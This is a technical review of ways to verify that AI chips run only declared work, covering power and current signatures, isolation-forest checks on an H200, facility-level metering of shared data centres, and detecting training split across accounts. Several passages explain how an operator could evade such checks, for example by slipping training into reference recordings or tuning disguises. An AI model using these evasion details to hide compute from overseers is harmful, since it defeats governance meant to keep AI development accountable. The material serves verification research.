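Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording in the H200 set contains at least one complete optimiser update. For three models, they accumulated fewer batches so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. The 97% figure therefore doesn't cover windows without an optimiser update, which is the clearest mark of training, and a large run may produce many such windows.

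If updates last u seconds and begin every T seconds, the chance that a window of W seconds contains a complete one is

(W − u) / T

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 16,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, and uses 16 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step then needs 3.84 × 10^19 operations and lasts six seconds. If the update takes a tenth of a second, 82% of five-second windows will contain a complete one. With half as many chips, the step lasts 12 seconds and the figure falls to 41%.

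The remaining windows still contain forward and backward passes, and the forest might recognise some of them, but the overseer can't tell how many from the published accuracy. A longer window would solve the problem of missing updates, but each update would be a smaller part of what the features summarise, so the overseer would have to rely more on the test for dips.

Five seconds may be enough for many runs. At the step frequencies that Kimpson and colleagues assume, a training step lasts at most 2 seconds and a fine-tuning step at most 3.3 seconds. But real step times depend on batch size and the number of chips.

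Large runs may differ in other ways. Developers often divide the optimiser's work among the chips, so each chip updates only some of the weights and its dip is shorter. But exchanging gradients between chips adds pauses that a single H200 does not have. Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect on several GPUs than on one, with detection rates of at least 99.6% for disguises that were not in the classifier's training data. They attribute this partly to the traffic between GPUs. Their nine readings do not cover the direct links that carry much of this traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly. They used at most eight GPUs at once.

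The tests also omit some kinds of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference consists entirely of forward passes over whole texts, much like prefill, and none of their models generated an answer. Rahman and Tajdari included models that generate text, but say they did not test serving many users at once, which is what the three honest tenants in the cloud provider's building do all day.

Kimpson shows how much such gaps can matter. He ran two forests published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own H200 recordings, which came from a much smaller model than any of theirs. The forest that learned only from undisguised work flagged 2.4% of prefill windows as training, but it missed one of three hidden training runs completely. The other forest, which also learned from disguised training, caught all three runs but also flagged every prefill window as training.

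Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and his features differed slightly, which may explain part of the failure. But a provider using the second forest would have accused an honest tenant of training whenever the tenant's model processed a prompt. The provider could not have predicted this from the published accuracy.

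## Checking one accelerator against declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's forests were built without examples of the serving that Kimpson ran on his H200, so nobody could predict whether they would mistake it for training. An overseer can avoid this problem by recording the tenant's own serving and flagging whatever differs from it, but must be sure that the chip was doing only permitted work during the recording.

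### Fingerprints of permitted work

Scher and Thiergart described this idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They doubted that an ordinary classifier would work against a state. They thought a state could probably make training resemble serving if it accepted a slower run, and that even doubling the training time might not deter it.

One proposal would give inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. While they confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, they would record a signature of that work, such as its power draw. After that, they would rely on measurements alone and ask to see code again only if the measurements matched no approved signature. An operator hiding forbidden work would then have to make its measurements match those of a particular approved job.

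Even temporary access is intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with restricted contact with their own government, until the secrets they had seen were out of date. But they expect the signature to depend little on the content of the requests. A model should load the chip in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record signatures from harmless requests and never see the sensitive ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that the overseer could instead record the signatures on its own chips. The operator would then not have to host inspectors, but signatures recorded on one chip would have to be valid for another.

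Arms-control inspectors face a similar problem when they verify nuclear warheads, because they are not allowed to see the design. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) describes two ways to confirm that an object is a warhead. Inspectors can test for attributes, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, or they can compare the object's radiation with a template recorded from a warhead they believe to be genuine. Checking an accelerator against declared work resembles the template comparison, while using a classifier to detect training resembles the attribute test. Templates can be very simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that identifies plutonium warhead components from just 16 numbers. It is based on an older system that the Pantex weapons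 plant in the US has used since 1994.

Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. But the most fundamental problem with a template is showing that the reference item, or "golden warhead", is authentic. If a state supplied a fake as the reference, later fakes would match it. Inspectors can reduce this risk by choosing the reference at random from warheads already deployed on missiles. An overseer of AI chips would gain less from a random choice, since the operator could run the same dishonest program on every chip.

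### What Kimpson recorded

Kimpson found no earlier study that had tested the idea with measurements from outside the chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 while it ran a language model with 168 million parameters.

The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Idling is included because a tenant's chip often waits for requests, and the overseer doesn't want an alarm each time. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, non-AI work and training under five kinds of disguise. In one, training ran beside declared serving on the same accelerator, using the capacity that serving left spare. In another, short episodes of training alternated with serving. Because the recordings are continuous, Kimpson could test whether a detector flags training that starts and stops in the middle of permitted work.

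He cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each window to 25 features, which he adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. He then kept three sets of recordings apart by date:

- 680 windows of decode, prefill and idling, to which he fitted the detector
- 340 windows from a later day, half decode and half idling, from which he set the threshold
- a test day between the two, which he used for neither purpose

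The first two sets together make up the reference. Each has its own job, and a mistake in either can disable the detector.

### How an isolation forest scores a window

The detector is an isolation forest. Like a random forest, it consists of many decision trees, but it is trained without labels. Each tree picks a random feature and a random value within that feature's range, then splits the windows at that value. It repeats this within each group until the windows are separated or the tree reaches a depth limit. Liu (2017) explains in *Anomaly detection using isolation* that this method finds unusual data because anomalies are few and different, which makes them easy to isolate.

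Suppose ten windows differ in one feature. Nine have values between 0.1 and 0.2, and the tenth has a value of 0.9. A random division between 0.1 and 0.9 has an 87.5% chance of falling in the gap and isolating the tenth window at once. A window in the middle of the other nine will usually need several more divisions. The forest averages the number of divisions over all its trees, 500 in Kimpson's case, and converts the average into a score:

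s = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of divisions for the window, and c is the number expected in a random tree of that size. A window that takes c divisions scores 0.5, and one that takes c/2 scores 0.71.

To score a new window, the program sends it down the existing trees. If the window's features lie outside the range of the declared work, it ends up on the outermost branches, which tend to be short, and gets a high score. The score therefore measures how much the window differs from the declared work. Because the trees contain no information about training, the score can't be used to tell how closely the window resembles it.

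Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629 so that 5% of the windows in the threshold set would score above it. Most of those windows came from idling, which had unusually high scores that day. The threshold was therefore high relative to decode scores, and the detector flagged far fewer than 5% of decode windows.

### A day of serving with training hidden in it

On the test day, the detector flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Across all the decode recordings, it flagged only windows at the very start of a run. It flagged every window in which training ran beside serving, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each other kind of disguise. Kimpson measured the detection rates for disguises on recordings from the development days, before he scored the test day. He fitted the forest without any recordings of training workloads from any day, but he did not confirm the rates on fresh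 recordings.

Kimpson used the test day for a stricter trial, running the detector as a continuous monitor. It scored a new five-second window every second, raised an alarm when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold, and ended the alarm after five in a row did not. The day's serving contained 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Kimpson left out four that the recording cut short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188.

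In 47 of these episodes, an alarm was already on at the start, presumably left over from the episode before. The other 141 each set off a new alarm, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Since the rule requires three flagged windows, one second apart, a window probably needed to contain only about a second of training to exceed the threshold.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 28 minutes were decode, with no false alarms. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for a chip that serves continuously. The test day included no declared prefill. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about how often an honest, busy tenant would set off the alarm.

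The results do not depend much on the exact settings. Kimpson varied the share of threshold windows above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and separately tried alarm rules ranging from two flagged windows out of three to five out of five. The monitor detected all 188 episodes with every setting, with at most two alarms on decode and four on idling.

### When the reference is wrong

Kimpson then damaged the reference in several ways. Some kinds of damage caused constant alarms on permitted work, which he calls a loud failure because the overseer can tell that something is wrong. Others made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm on permitted work, which he calls a silent failure.

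| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Prefill missing from both sets | Not tested | Every prefill window flagged | Loud |
| Only decode in both sets | Every window of training beside serving flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idling | Loud |
| Only decode in the fit; decode and idling in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
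| A little training in the threshold set | Closest disguised run missed | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
| Training in the fit | Similar training missed | No more windows flagged than before | Silent |

An honest oversight can cause either kind of failure. If inspectors forget to record idling, the monitor treats it as undeclared work and raises an alarm whenever the chip is idle, so they soon find the mistake. The oversight is harder to notice if they leave idling out of the fit but include it in the threshold set. The forest gives idling a high score because it has learned only what decode looks like. Idling makes up half the threshold set, so the threshold rises to 0.786. No hidden training scored that high, so the monitor detected none of it, yet it raised as few alarms on serving as the working monitor. The forest had not learned what prefill looks like either, but the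 higher threshold suppressed the prefill alarms that would have revealed the problem.

An operator could produce the same effect deliberately by training while the inspectors record. Kimpson added windows of ordinary training to the 340 in the threshold set. With 18 added, about a minute and a half of training in a half-hour recording, the monitor stopped detecting the disguised run that most resembled declared work. The rule allows 5% of windows to score above the threshold, and 18 is just over 5% of the enlarged set of 358. The training windows alone could therefore fill that share, and the threshold rose into the range of their scores.

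If the data used to fit the forest includes training, the forest can no longer isolate training windows quickly, because the data contains similar windows. When ordinary full fine-tuning made up 7% of that data, the monitor missed all the full fine-tuning in a run from another day. It still flagged about a third of the disguised run's windows when ordinary training made up over 40% of the data, and missed that run completely only at 60%.

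These experiments used training from Kimpson's own recordings, and an adversary might choose its contamination more cleverly. Kimpson concludes that a real overseer needs to witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train. How to guarantee those conditions is an open problem, similar to the golden warhead problem in arms control. A classifier could screen recordings that the operator offers as declared work, but the obvious candidate, Gargiulo and Kulp's second forest, misclassified all of Kimpson's prefill as training.

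### Testing the monitor with known training

A monitor that can't detect training may raise as few alarms as one that can, so the overseer has to test it. Kimpson recommends using positive controls, which are recordings the overseer knows contain training. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training from the development days. The monitor that had idling only in its threshold set flagged 0.17% of them, so a single control run would have revealed the problem.

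The same control would not have exposed the contaminated threshold. With 18 windows of training in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run entirely. For example, ordinary training might score 0.70 and a disguised run 0.66. If contamination raises the threshold from 0.63 to 0.68, ordinary training still sets off the alarm but the disguised run no longer does. A control therefore has to resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden training does.

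The monitor also has to be tested with the right kind of training. When full fine-tuning contaminated the data used to fit the monitor, it missed full fine-tuning but still flagged every window of low-rank adaptation. An overseer who tested only with low-rank adaptation would have thought the monitor was working.

The overseer can build the detector without examples of disguised training but needs them to test whether it works, which removes part of the method's appeal. The overseer also can't test the detector against disguises that nobody has thought of.

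### A thin margin

The scores of declared and undeclared work are close together. With the complete reference, declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because of the first window of each decode run.

The disguised run that came closest to declared work ran training beside serving. Its lowest score was 0.658, above the threshold of 0.629. That threshold came from only two recordings of 14 minutes each. Kimpson estimated a range for how much the threshold might have varied by chance, and the upper end was 0.641, which leaves a margin of 0.017. A slightly different recording of idling could remove much of that margin.

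He did not tune any of his disguises against the detector, and he did not test the kind that worked best against the classifiers in earlier studies. An operator who knew the method could look for training that scores a little lower. The 100% detection rate therefore holds only for disguises designed without the check in mind, and the well-resourced state that Scher and Thiergart consider would design its disguises to evade it.

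### How long a reference lasts, and how large it grows

A signature is useful only if serving looks similar from day to day. Kimpson recorded decode on four days over a five-day period. With the complete reference, which includes recordings from several days, the detector flagged 5 of 850 decode windows.

A reference from a single session did much worse. In an exploratory test, Kimpson built small references from ten windows of one decode run, covering about four minutes, and checked the other recordings against them. On average, they flagged 29% of decode from other days. They also flagged 11% of the rest of their own run, so some of the 29% reflects the small size of the reference, and the rest suggests a real change between days. The 29% is not directly comparable with the 0.6% for the full reference, because Kimpson set the threshold differently in this test. Still, inspectors should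 probably expect to record on several days, which would lengthen their temporary access to the operator's code. Five days of recordings also cannot show how months of use or a software update would affect the signature.

The reference must include every kind of work that the tenant declares. One forest can cover several kinds. When Kimpson included prefill in the fit, his forest flagged only 1 of 170 prefill windows, though he had fitted it to those same windows. But his tenant served one small model in a simple way, and he did not test how the reference grows as the declaration gets longer. Suppose a tenant serves five models, each at four levels of demand, and the overseer records prefill and decode separately. That makes 40 kinds of work. Recording each for 14 minutes on four different days would take about 37 hours, and adding a sixth model would require more recordings.

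It is also unclear how finely the overseer should divide the work into types. Scher and Thiergart could not say whether a model running on 128 chips would leave the same signature as the same model on 16. They expect much of the world's AI hardware to serve a few popular models, which would keep the list manageable. This fits the experience with warheads, where templates suit inspections of many items of the same type. A cloud provider with hundreds of tenants, each running something different, would be harder to check this way.

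A longer list may also weaken detection, because each kind of work added to the reference widens what the detector accepts. With a margin of 0.017, the next addition might well score close to hidden training. Nobody has measured this effect yet, and it probably matters more for practical use than a small improvement in the detection rate.

### Compared with classifiers on the same chip

Kimpson also fitted random forests like Gargiulo and Kulp's to recordings from his H200. The table compares them on the disguised run that most resembled declared work.

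| Detector | Examples used to fit it | Disguised run detected | Decode flagged | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared-work check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% | Something undeclared ran |
| Full classifier | Declared work, ordinary training, other disguises, non-AI work | 100% | 1.5% | Training |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, ordinary training, non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% | Training |
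| Classifier from separate recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work recorded to Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 0.0% | Training |

The full classifier did nearly as well as the declared-work check. It detected all 188 episodes on the test day and was weak against only one kind of disguise, for which it flagged 76% of windows in the worst run. It raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, while the declared-work check raised none, but the recording is too short to conclude much from this difference.

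Its threshold looks fragile, however. Nearly all declared windows in the threshold set scored exactly zero, so the 5% rule put the threshold at zero too. Once the classifier labels a window as AI work, a vote for training from just one of 500 trees is enough to flag it. A small change in the tenant's serving could therefore change the result.

The classifier trained on separate recordings missed almost all of the disguised run and flagged every window of declared prefill. Kimpson cautions that the workloads in those recordings were also designed differently, so the result does not show that classifiers are worse in general. It does suggest that much of the full classifier's success came from training on the tenant's declared work. A dependable classifier may therefore need the same recordings as the declared-work check, plus examples of training workloads.

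The two methods differ most in what the overseer can conclude from an alarm. The declared-work check was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, and the classifier never was. The check also flagged training runs in which Kimpson discarded every update, so the model never changed. The overseer can't use the score to tell which kind of work raised the alarm, because non-AI work, ordinary training and disguised training all score about the same. If an agreement requires the operator to declare everything, all of these alarms are justified and worth investigating. But a cloud provider that objects only to secret training would have to investigate every tenant who tried a new program.

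Both detectors can use the same current probe, so an overseer could run them together. If only the declared-work check raises an alarm, harmless undeclared work becomes a more likely explanation, though the classifier could also miss harmful work that the tenant had disguised.

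## Telling tenants apart on shared hardware

Kimpson's monitor measured one chip used by one tenant, whose declared work he had recorded beforehand. In the cloud provider's building, four tenants share the hardware, so a sensor may pick up signals from several of them at once. Whether the provider can still tell which tenant is training a model depends on how it divides the hardware and where it measures.

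### How tenants share, and what a sensor picks up

Many providers rent out whole servers, often with eight accelerators each. Only one tenant uses those chips during the lease, so a current probe, the on-chip telemetry or a meter on the server's power supply records only that tenant's work. The methods for single accelerators apply with little change. A rack or facility meter measures the combined power draw of multiple tenants.

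A provider can also partition one accelerator and give each tenant a fixed share of its arithmetic units and memory. All the partitions draw current through the same cable, so a probe measures only their combined current. Kimpson's monitor detected training that ran beside serving on one H200, but on a partitioned chip the same alarm would cast suspicion on every tenant. The reference recording might also have to cover combinations of permitted jobs, and three tenants with four kinds of declared work each could produce 64 combinations.

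Jobs can also take turns on a chip. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models systems in which serving has priority on the chips and queued jobs, such as training, use whatever is left. Some systems can interrupt a queued job, save its state and resume it later. If only one job uses a chip at a time, a probe measures one tenant at a time, but the provider has to match the recording to the switch times. A five-second window that spans a switch contains work from both tenants.

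### Ten thousand serving chips and a few training chips

Serving and training add up differently at a facility meter. Suppose N chips serve unrelated users, and the power of each varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ. At any moment some chips are above their average and others below, so most of the variation cancels. The variances add to Nσ², and the standard deviation of the total is

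σ × √N

The chips in a training job all compute at the same time and all wait at the same time. If each swings by a watts between the two phases, K chips together swing by

a × K

If 10,000 serving chips each vary independently by 150 watts, a figure assumed for illustration, their total power varies by 150 × √10,000 watts, or 15 kilowatts. For training, Kimpson and colleagues use a peak of 850 watts per chip and a typical drop of 30%, which gives a swing of 255 watts per chip. A training job on 400 chips swings by 102 kilowatts and stands out clearly, although it uses only about 4% of the chips. A job on 40 chips swings by about 10 kilowatts, which is less than the serving chips' normal variation.

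This comparison slightly overstates the training job's variation, because 255 watts is the full swing from peak to trough. If the two phases last equally long, the standard deviation is half the swing, or 51 kilowatts for 400 chips and 5 kilowatts for 40. A job would need about 118 chips to match the variation from serving. However, *EasyRider* reports an 80% drop for an H100, which would more than double the swing.

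With a hundred times as many serving chips, the variation grows only tenfold, so a job would need about 1,180 chips to match it. A job that uses a fixed number of chips is therefore easier to hide at a larger site, but one that uses a fixed percentage of the site's chips is harder to hide.

Measurements from real data centres fit this pattern. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of language-model workloads in the cloud, which compared the equipment's power draw with its rated maximum. Training left only about 3% to spare because all the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21%, even though individual servers had high peaks.

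### What a longer recording adds

A training job too small to see in the raw total may still be detectable, because training concentrates its variation at one frequency while serving spreads it over many. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, decode fluctuates at all rates between 0.1 and 4 times a second. A 16-second recording can divide this range into about 62 frequency bands. If the 15 kilowatts of serving variation is spread evenly, about 1.9 kilowatts falls in each band. A 40-chip training job with equal phases would show up because it puts about 4.6 kilowatts into the band that contains its step frequency.

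A ten-chip job would put only 1.1 kilowatts into its band, adding 37% to the variance that serving contributes there. The overseer couldn't notice this in one recording, because serving's contribution to a single band varies by about 100% between recordings. Averaging n recordings divides this variation by √n, which reduces it to 24% after five minutes (18 recordings) and 7% after an hour (225 recordings). After an hour, the extra 37% is more than five times the remaining variation.

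This is close to a best case. The training job has to keep its step frequency within one band, the serving has to stay at a steady level, and no other job can repeat at the same frequency. Most importantly, the serving chips have to vary independently.

### When the chips do not vary independently

Serving chips share their users' habits. When people start work or go to bed, demand rises or falls on all the chips together. If every pair of chips has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes

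σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of just 1% among the 10,000 chips raises the variation in their total power from 15 to about 151 kilowatts, which is more than the swing of the 400-chip job.

Demand changes slowly over the day. If the total rises by a megawatt over four hours, it changes by only about 0.07 kilowatts each second. Filtering out slow changes removes most of this daily variation and leaves the one-second rhythm of training. But chips may also fluctuate more when they are busy, so a threshold that suits 3 a.m. may cause false alarms in the evening. The overseer can allow for this by comparing each hour with the same hour on other days, which requires at least several days of recordings.

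Faster correlations are harder to remove. A large model may need eight chips, which work through each request together. The 10,000 chips then behave like 1,250 independent units, each varying by up to 1,200 watts, and the total varies by 42 kilowatts instead of 15. Kimpson and colleagues modelled all the serving in their facility as one unit. They point out that variations from separate copies of a model would partly cancel, so in this respect their simulated serving is a harder background than serving at a real site with many copies.

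Training jobs from different tenants may also affect each other. Operators often connect more equipment than their power supply could support at full load, and slow the chips down when total power reaches a cap. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) analyses whether this could bring unrelated jobs into step. In the paper's model, a cap that acts quickly pushes the jobs' main rhythms apart, because each job slows down when the others are at their peak. The jobs can lock together if the control system responds with a delay of more than half a training step. Nearly identical jobs can also lock at a multiple of their step frequency when the delay is shorter. If jobs locked together, their combined power swing would grow in proportion to the number of jobs, and several permitted jobs could look like one large one. Le Roux Tardif has no data from a real facility,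 but says that measuring two jobs under one cap could test the prediction.

### Studies of mixed loads

Majumder and colleagues studied how the mix of serving and queued jobs affects a site's power. They simulated a shared pool of GPUs using records of 98,000 jobs on an MIT computing system and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They kept the number of GPUs and the overall utilisation fixed and varied only the share of work that was serving.

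Total power was often steadier with a mixture of serving and queued jobs than with either alone, because queued jobs filled the gaps when serving demand fell. Serving demand rose from midday into the evening while queued work declined, so the total varied less across the day than either part. But when the system was busy, power changed more sharply from one 15-minute interval to the next with a mixture, because changes in serving demand reach the power supply almost immediately.

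A steady total power draw is therefore no evidence that a site is only serving, because training that uses idle capacity at night makes the total steadier. Such training may be easier to notice in a single tenant's records. Majumder and colleagues found that serving keeps a strong daily pattern and draws more power on weekdays than at weekends. A tenant who claims to serve office workers but draws the same power at 4 a.m. on a Sunday deserves a closer look, though it may just be processing a backlog of documents. The study covers periods from 15 minutes to days and does not examine the one-second rhythm of training.

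Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, modelled this faster rhythm because they were concerned about its effect on the electricity grid. They based their simulated facility on power recordings of training on a single GPU. Three versions of the facility drew the same average power but divided the training differently:

| Training in the facility | Swing from peak to trough, as a share of average power |
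|---|---|
| One job | 58% |
| Many jobs with step frequencies spread between 0.5 and 5 per second | 12% |
| Three large jobs with 40% of the demand, and many small ones | 29% |

Alexakis and colleagues consider the version with three large jobs the most realistic for a site with many tenants. These jobs complete 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4 steps per second, so they repeatedly drift in and out of alignment. Two jobs whose step frequencies differ by Δf realign every 1/Δf seconds, so the jobs running at 1.2 and 1.4 steps per second realign every five seconds. The size of the swing therefore depends on both the number of large jobs and how they line up, and an overseer can't infer how much training is happening from it alone. Alexakis and colleagues also model serving as almost constant, so they don't test whether it could mask a training job.

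A limited search found no published test of whether an external meter can detect training at a real site with many tenants. The nearest experiment is also by Alexakis and colleagues. With permission, they made the load on several processor nodes of a top-20 supercomputer rise and fall once a second. They used only a small share of the machine, but the rhythm appeared in the supply voltage at their laboratory, about a kilometre away. However, they had chosen the frequency and knew when the load began, whereas an overseer would have to find an unfamiliar rhythm among other tenants' work. The nodes also contained ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and no model was training.

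### From a rhythm to a name

Even from a clear rhythm at the facility meter, the provider can infer only that a training run is probably under way somewhere on the site. To act on this, it needs to know which of its four tenants is responsible.

One solution is to measure closer to the chips. Suppose a rack has 32 chips, with 16 training and 16 serving. Using the figures above, the power drawn by the training chips swings by about 4.1 kilowatts, while the power drawn by the serving chips varies by 0.6. At the site's meter, the same 4.1-kilowatt swing would have to be detected against 15 kilowatts of other variation. An inspector with one portable meter could trace the training job's rhythm from the site's supply to a hall and then to a rack, provided the job runs long enough.

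If every server has its own meter, the overseer can compare each one with the total. Alexakis and colleagues propose a score for this. Let p be the variation of one server's power around its average, and q the variation of everything else. The server's contribution to the fluctuation of the total is

ΔE = ∫ p² dt + 2 ∫ p × q dt

The integral of p² measures how much the server itself fluctuates. The integral of p × q is positive if the server moves with the rest of the site and negative if it moves against it. In a simulated facility with 5,040 nodes and three large jobs, the score ranked all 3,455 nodes of the large jobs above every other node. This was easier because the simulation kept the nodes of each job exactly in step.

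The score measures contribution to the total power swing on the grid, so it could mislead an overseer looking for hidden training. Suppose a permitted job's power draw swings by 100 kilowatts and a hidden job's by 20, at the same frequency but in opposite directions. The total swings by 80 kilowatts. It would swing by 100 without the hidden job, which therefore gets a negative score and appears to help the grid. An overseer looking for training should instead check each server's own rhythm, whether it moves with the others or against them.

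A meter reading doesn't identify the tenant by itself, so the provider also needs its scheduler's records of who was using which server. If a rhythm in the readings begins at 14:03 and stops at 02:40, the provider can look for jobs that started and ended at those times, and there are likely to be few. This doesn't work if a tenant has leased its servers for a year and runs its own scheduler on them, because the provider's records show only the lease. The lease is still enough to identify the tenant if the meter covers that tenant alone.

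When jobs take turns on the same hardware, the records need more detail. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (Elbakoury and Sharma, 2026) describes a design for logging software that can label each operation with a tenant and record when the scheduler suspended and resumed a job. Many of the paper's performance figures are illustrative, but the design shows what such records could contain. Matching records to the rhythm of training steps probably doesn't require very precise clocks. Elbakoury and Sharma put the error of ordinary network time at 0.5–2 milliseconds, which is at most 0.2% of a one-second step.

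Network data can show which servers are working on the same job. If several servers are training one model, the provider should see bursts of traffic between them whenever their power drops. The provider needs only the timing and volume of the traffic, not its content.

An inspector who suspects the provider itself can't rely on the scheduler's records, since the provider writes them.

### When some tenants may train

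A rule may allow one tenant to do what it forbids another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US bill that would extend export controls to remote use of computing hardware. If the government issued rules under the bill, cloud providers would have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed. Under a similar rule for training, a licensed tenant could train legally in the same rack as a tenant without the required licence.

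Finding a training rhythm at the facility meter would then mean little. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, which follows a rhythm as its frequency drifts, can't identify which run produces the rhythm or measure that run's size. In one test, they reduced the main training run's share of the AI workload's peak power to as little as 20%, and the detector still flagged every recording. But they gave the freed power to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs rather than to serving, and those jobs may have set off the detector. The test therefore does not show that the detector could find a small training run among a large amount of serving.

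The overseer could ask permitted tenants to declare their step frequencies and then look for any rhythm left over. This works only if there are few permitted tenants. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, the length of a step varies randomly by about 10%, which spreads each run's rhythm over a band of frequencies about 6% as wide as its step frequency. At most about 17 of these bands fit between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second without overlapping. With dozens of permitted runs, a hidden run would almost certainly overlap with another, and a longer recording would not separate them.

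More simply, the provider could reserve separate racks or halls, with their own meters, for tenants who are allowed to train. Any training rhythm on the other meters would then be suspicious. Alexakis and colleagues recommend that operators require tenants to declare training in advance, and that operators compare the power use of each tenant's machines with a model of training. They don't test how well this would expose a tenant who had declared only serving.

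### One job behind several accounts

Two tenants may be the same customer, because a developer can split a training run between accounts as well as between providers. Five accounts that each use 3 × 10^24 operations stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but together they use 1.5 × 10^25. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a bank transfer into small amounts to avoid a reporting requirement.

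Seferis and Fist argue that providers could probably detect this kind of cheating, under several assumptions. They assume that fewer than ten providers could host the largest training runs. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and keep basic records of every job, such as the hardware, duration, energy and network traffic. Providers would report large jobs to each other or to a central body, possibly using code numbers instead of names. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They would consider detection successful if it forced a cheating developer to take three years or more, because the resulting model would be out of date.

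Some of these assumptions do not hold yet. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify their customers' identities, but CNAS (2026), a US think tank, says that US providers have no binding duty to do so or to share the information with the government. Seferis and Fist describe reporting between providers as only partly in place. Their method also depends on recognising which jobs are training, so it could miss a disguised training job.

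*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a provider can detect a job spread over its own data centres relatively easily, because it can see all of them. Combining data from several providers is much harder, partly because the data are commercially sensitive and sharing them could raise antitrust problems. Even within one provider, accounts may belong to shell companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) raises this risk and suggests that providers share information and governments carry out spot checks.

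Physical measurements could help link accounts that appear unrelated. If two parts of a training run exchange gradients at every step, they have to stay in sync. Two independent jobs running at 0.90 and 0.95 steps per second would be half a cycle apart after ten seconds. If the servers of two supposedly unrelated tenants stay in sync for an hour, they are probably working on the same job, unless a shared power cap has synchronized them. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way to find split training runs, and it would fail if the parts ran one after another or rarely exchanged updates.

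The parts of a split run may also communicate over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests looking at how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which addresses, but warns that a developer could probably mask these patterns and that providers would need to share what they see. Investigators can also track purchases. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which is mainly about developers who spread a run over hardware at many sites, expects purchases on the necessary scale to be easy to notice when private companies make them. Inspecting one site could then provide evidence that leads investigators to the others.

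## Finding a training run in a facility's power draw

An inspector with only a meter on the site's power supply gets a single series of readings, the total power drawn by everything behind the meter. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for this situation. It searches the total for the repeating pattern of a large training run and tracks that pattern as the run speeds up or slows down. They tested it only on simulated power traces, so their results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

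### Why the whole site rises and falls together

The chips in a large training run compute and wait at the same time, so their power swings add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows power readings from a large run on racks of NVIDIA H100s. It reports that a chip can draw close to its rated maximum while it computes and little more than idle power while it exchanges data. Most of the fluctuation in the recorded run occurred at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with regular drops in power on all eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

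The rhythm can be strong enough to show up on the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews the field evidence on how data centres behave as electrical loads. A year of detailed grid measurements from the US utility Dominion contained a rhythm of about 0.40 cycles per second. It came from data-centre workloads that alternated between high and low power, though it looked at first like a stability problem in the grid.

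Inference should produce smaller power swings than training because fewer servers work in step with each other, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the rhythm drifts

Every step of a training run waits for the slowest chip, so one slow component can delay thousands of others. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs. They estimated how fast each job would have run if all its chips had kept pace, and found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than that. Common causes were models divided unevenly between chips, batches with texts of very different lengths, and pauses while the software freed memory.

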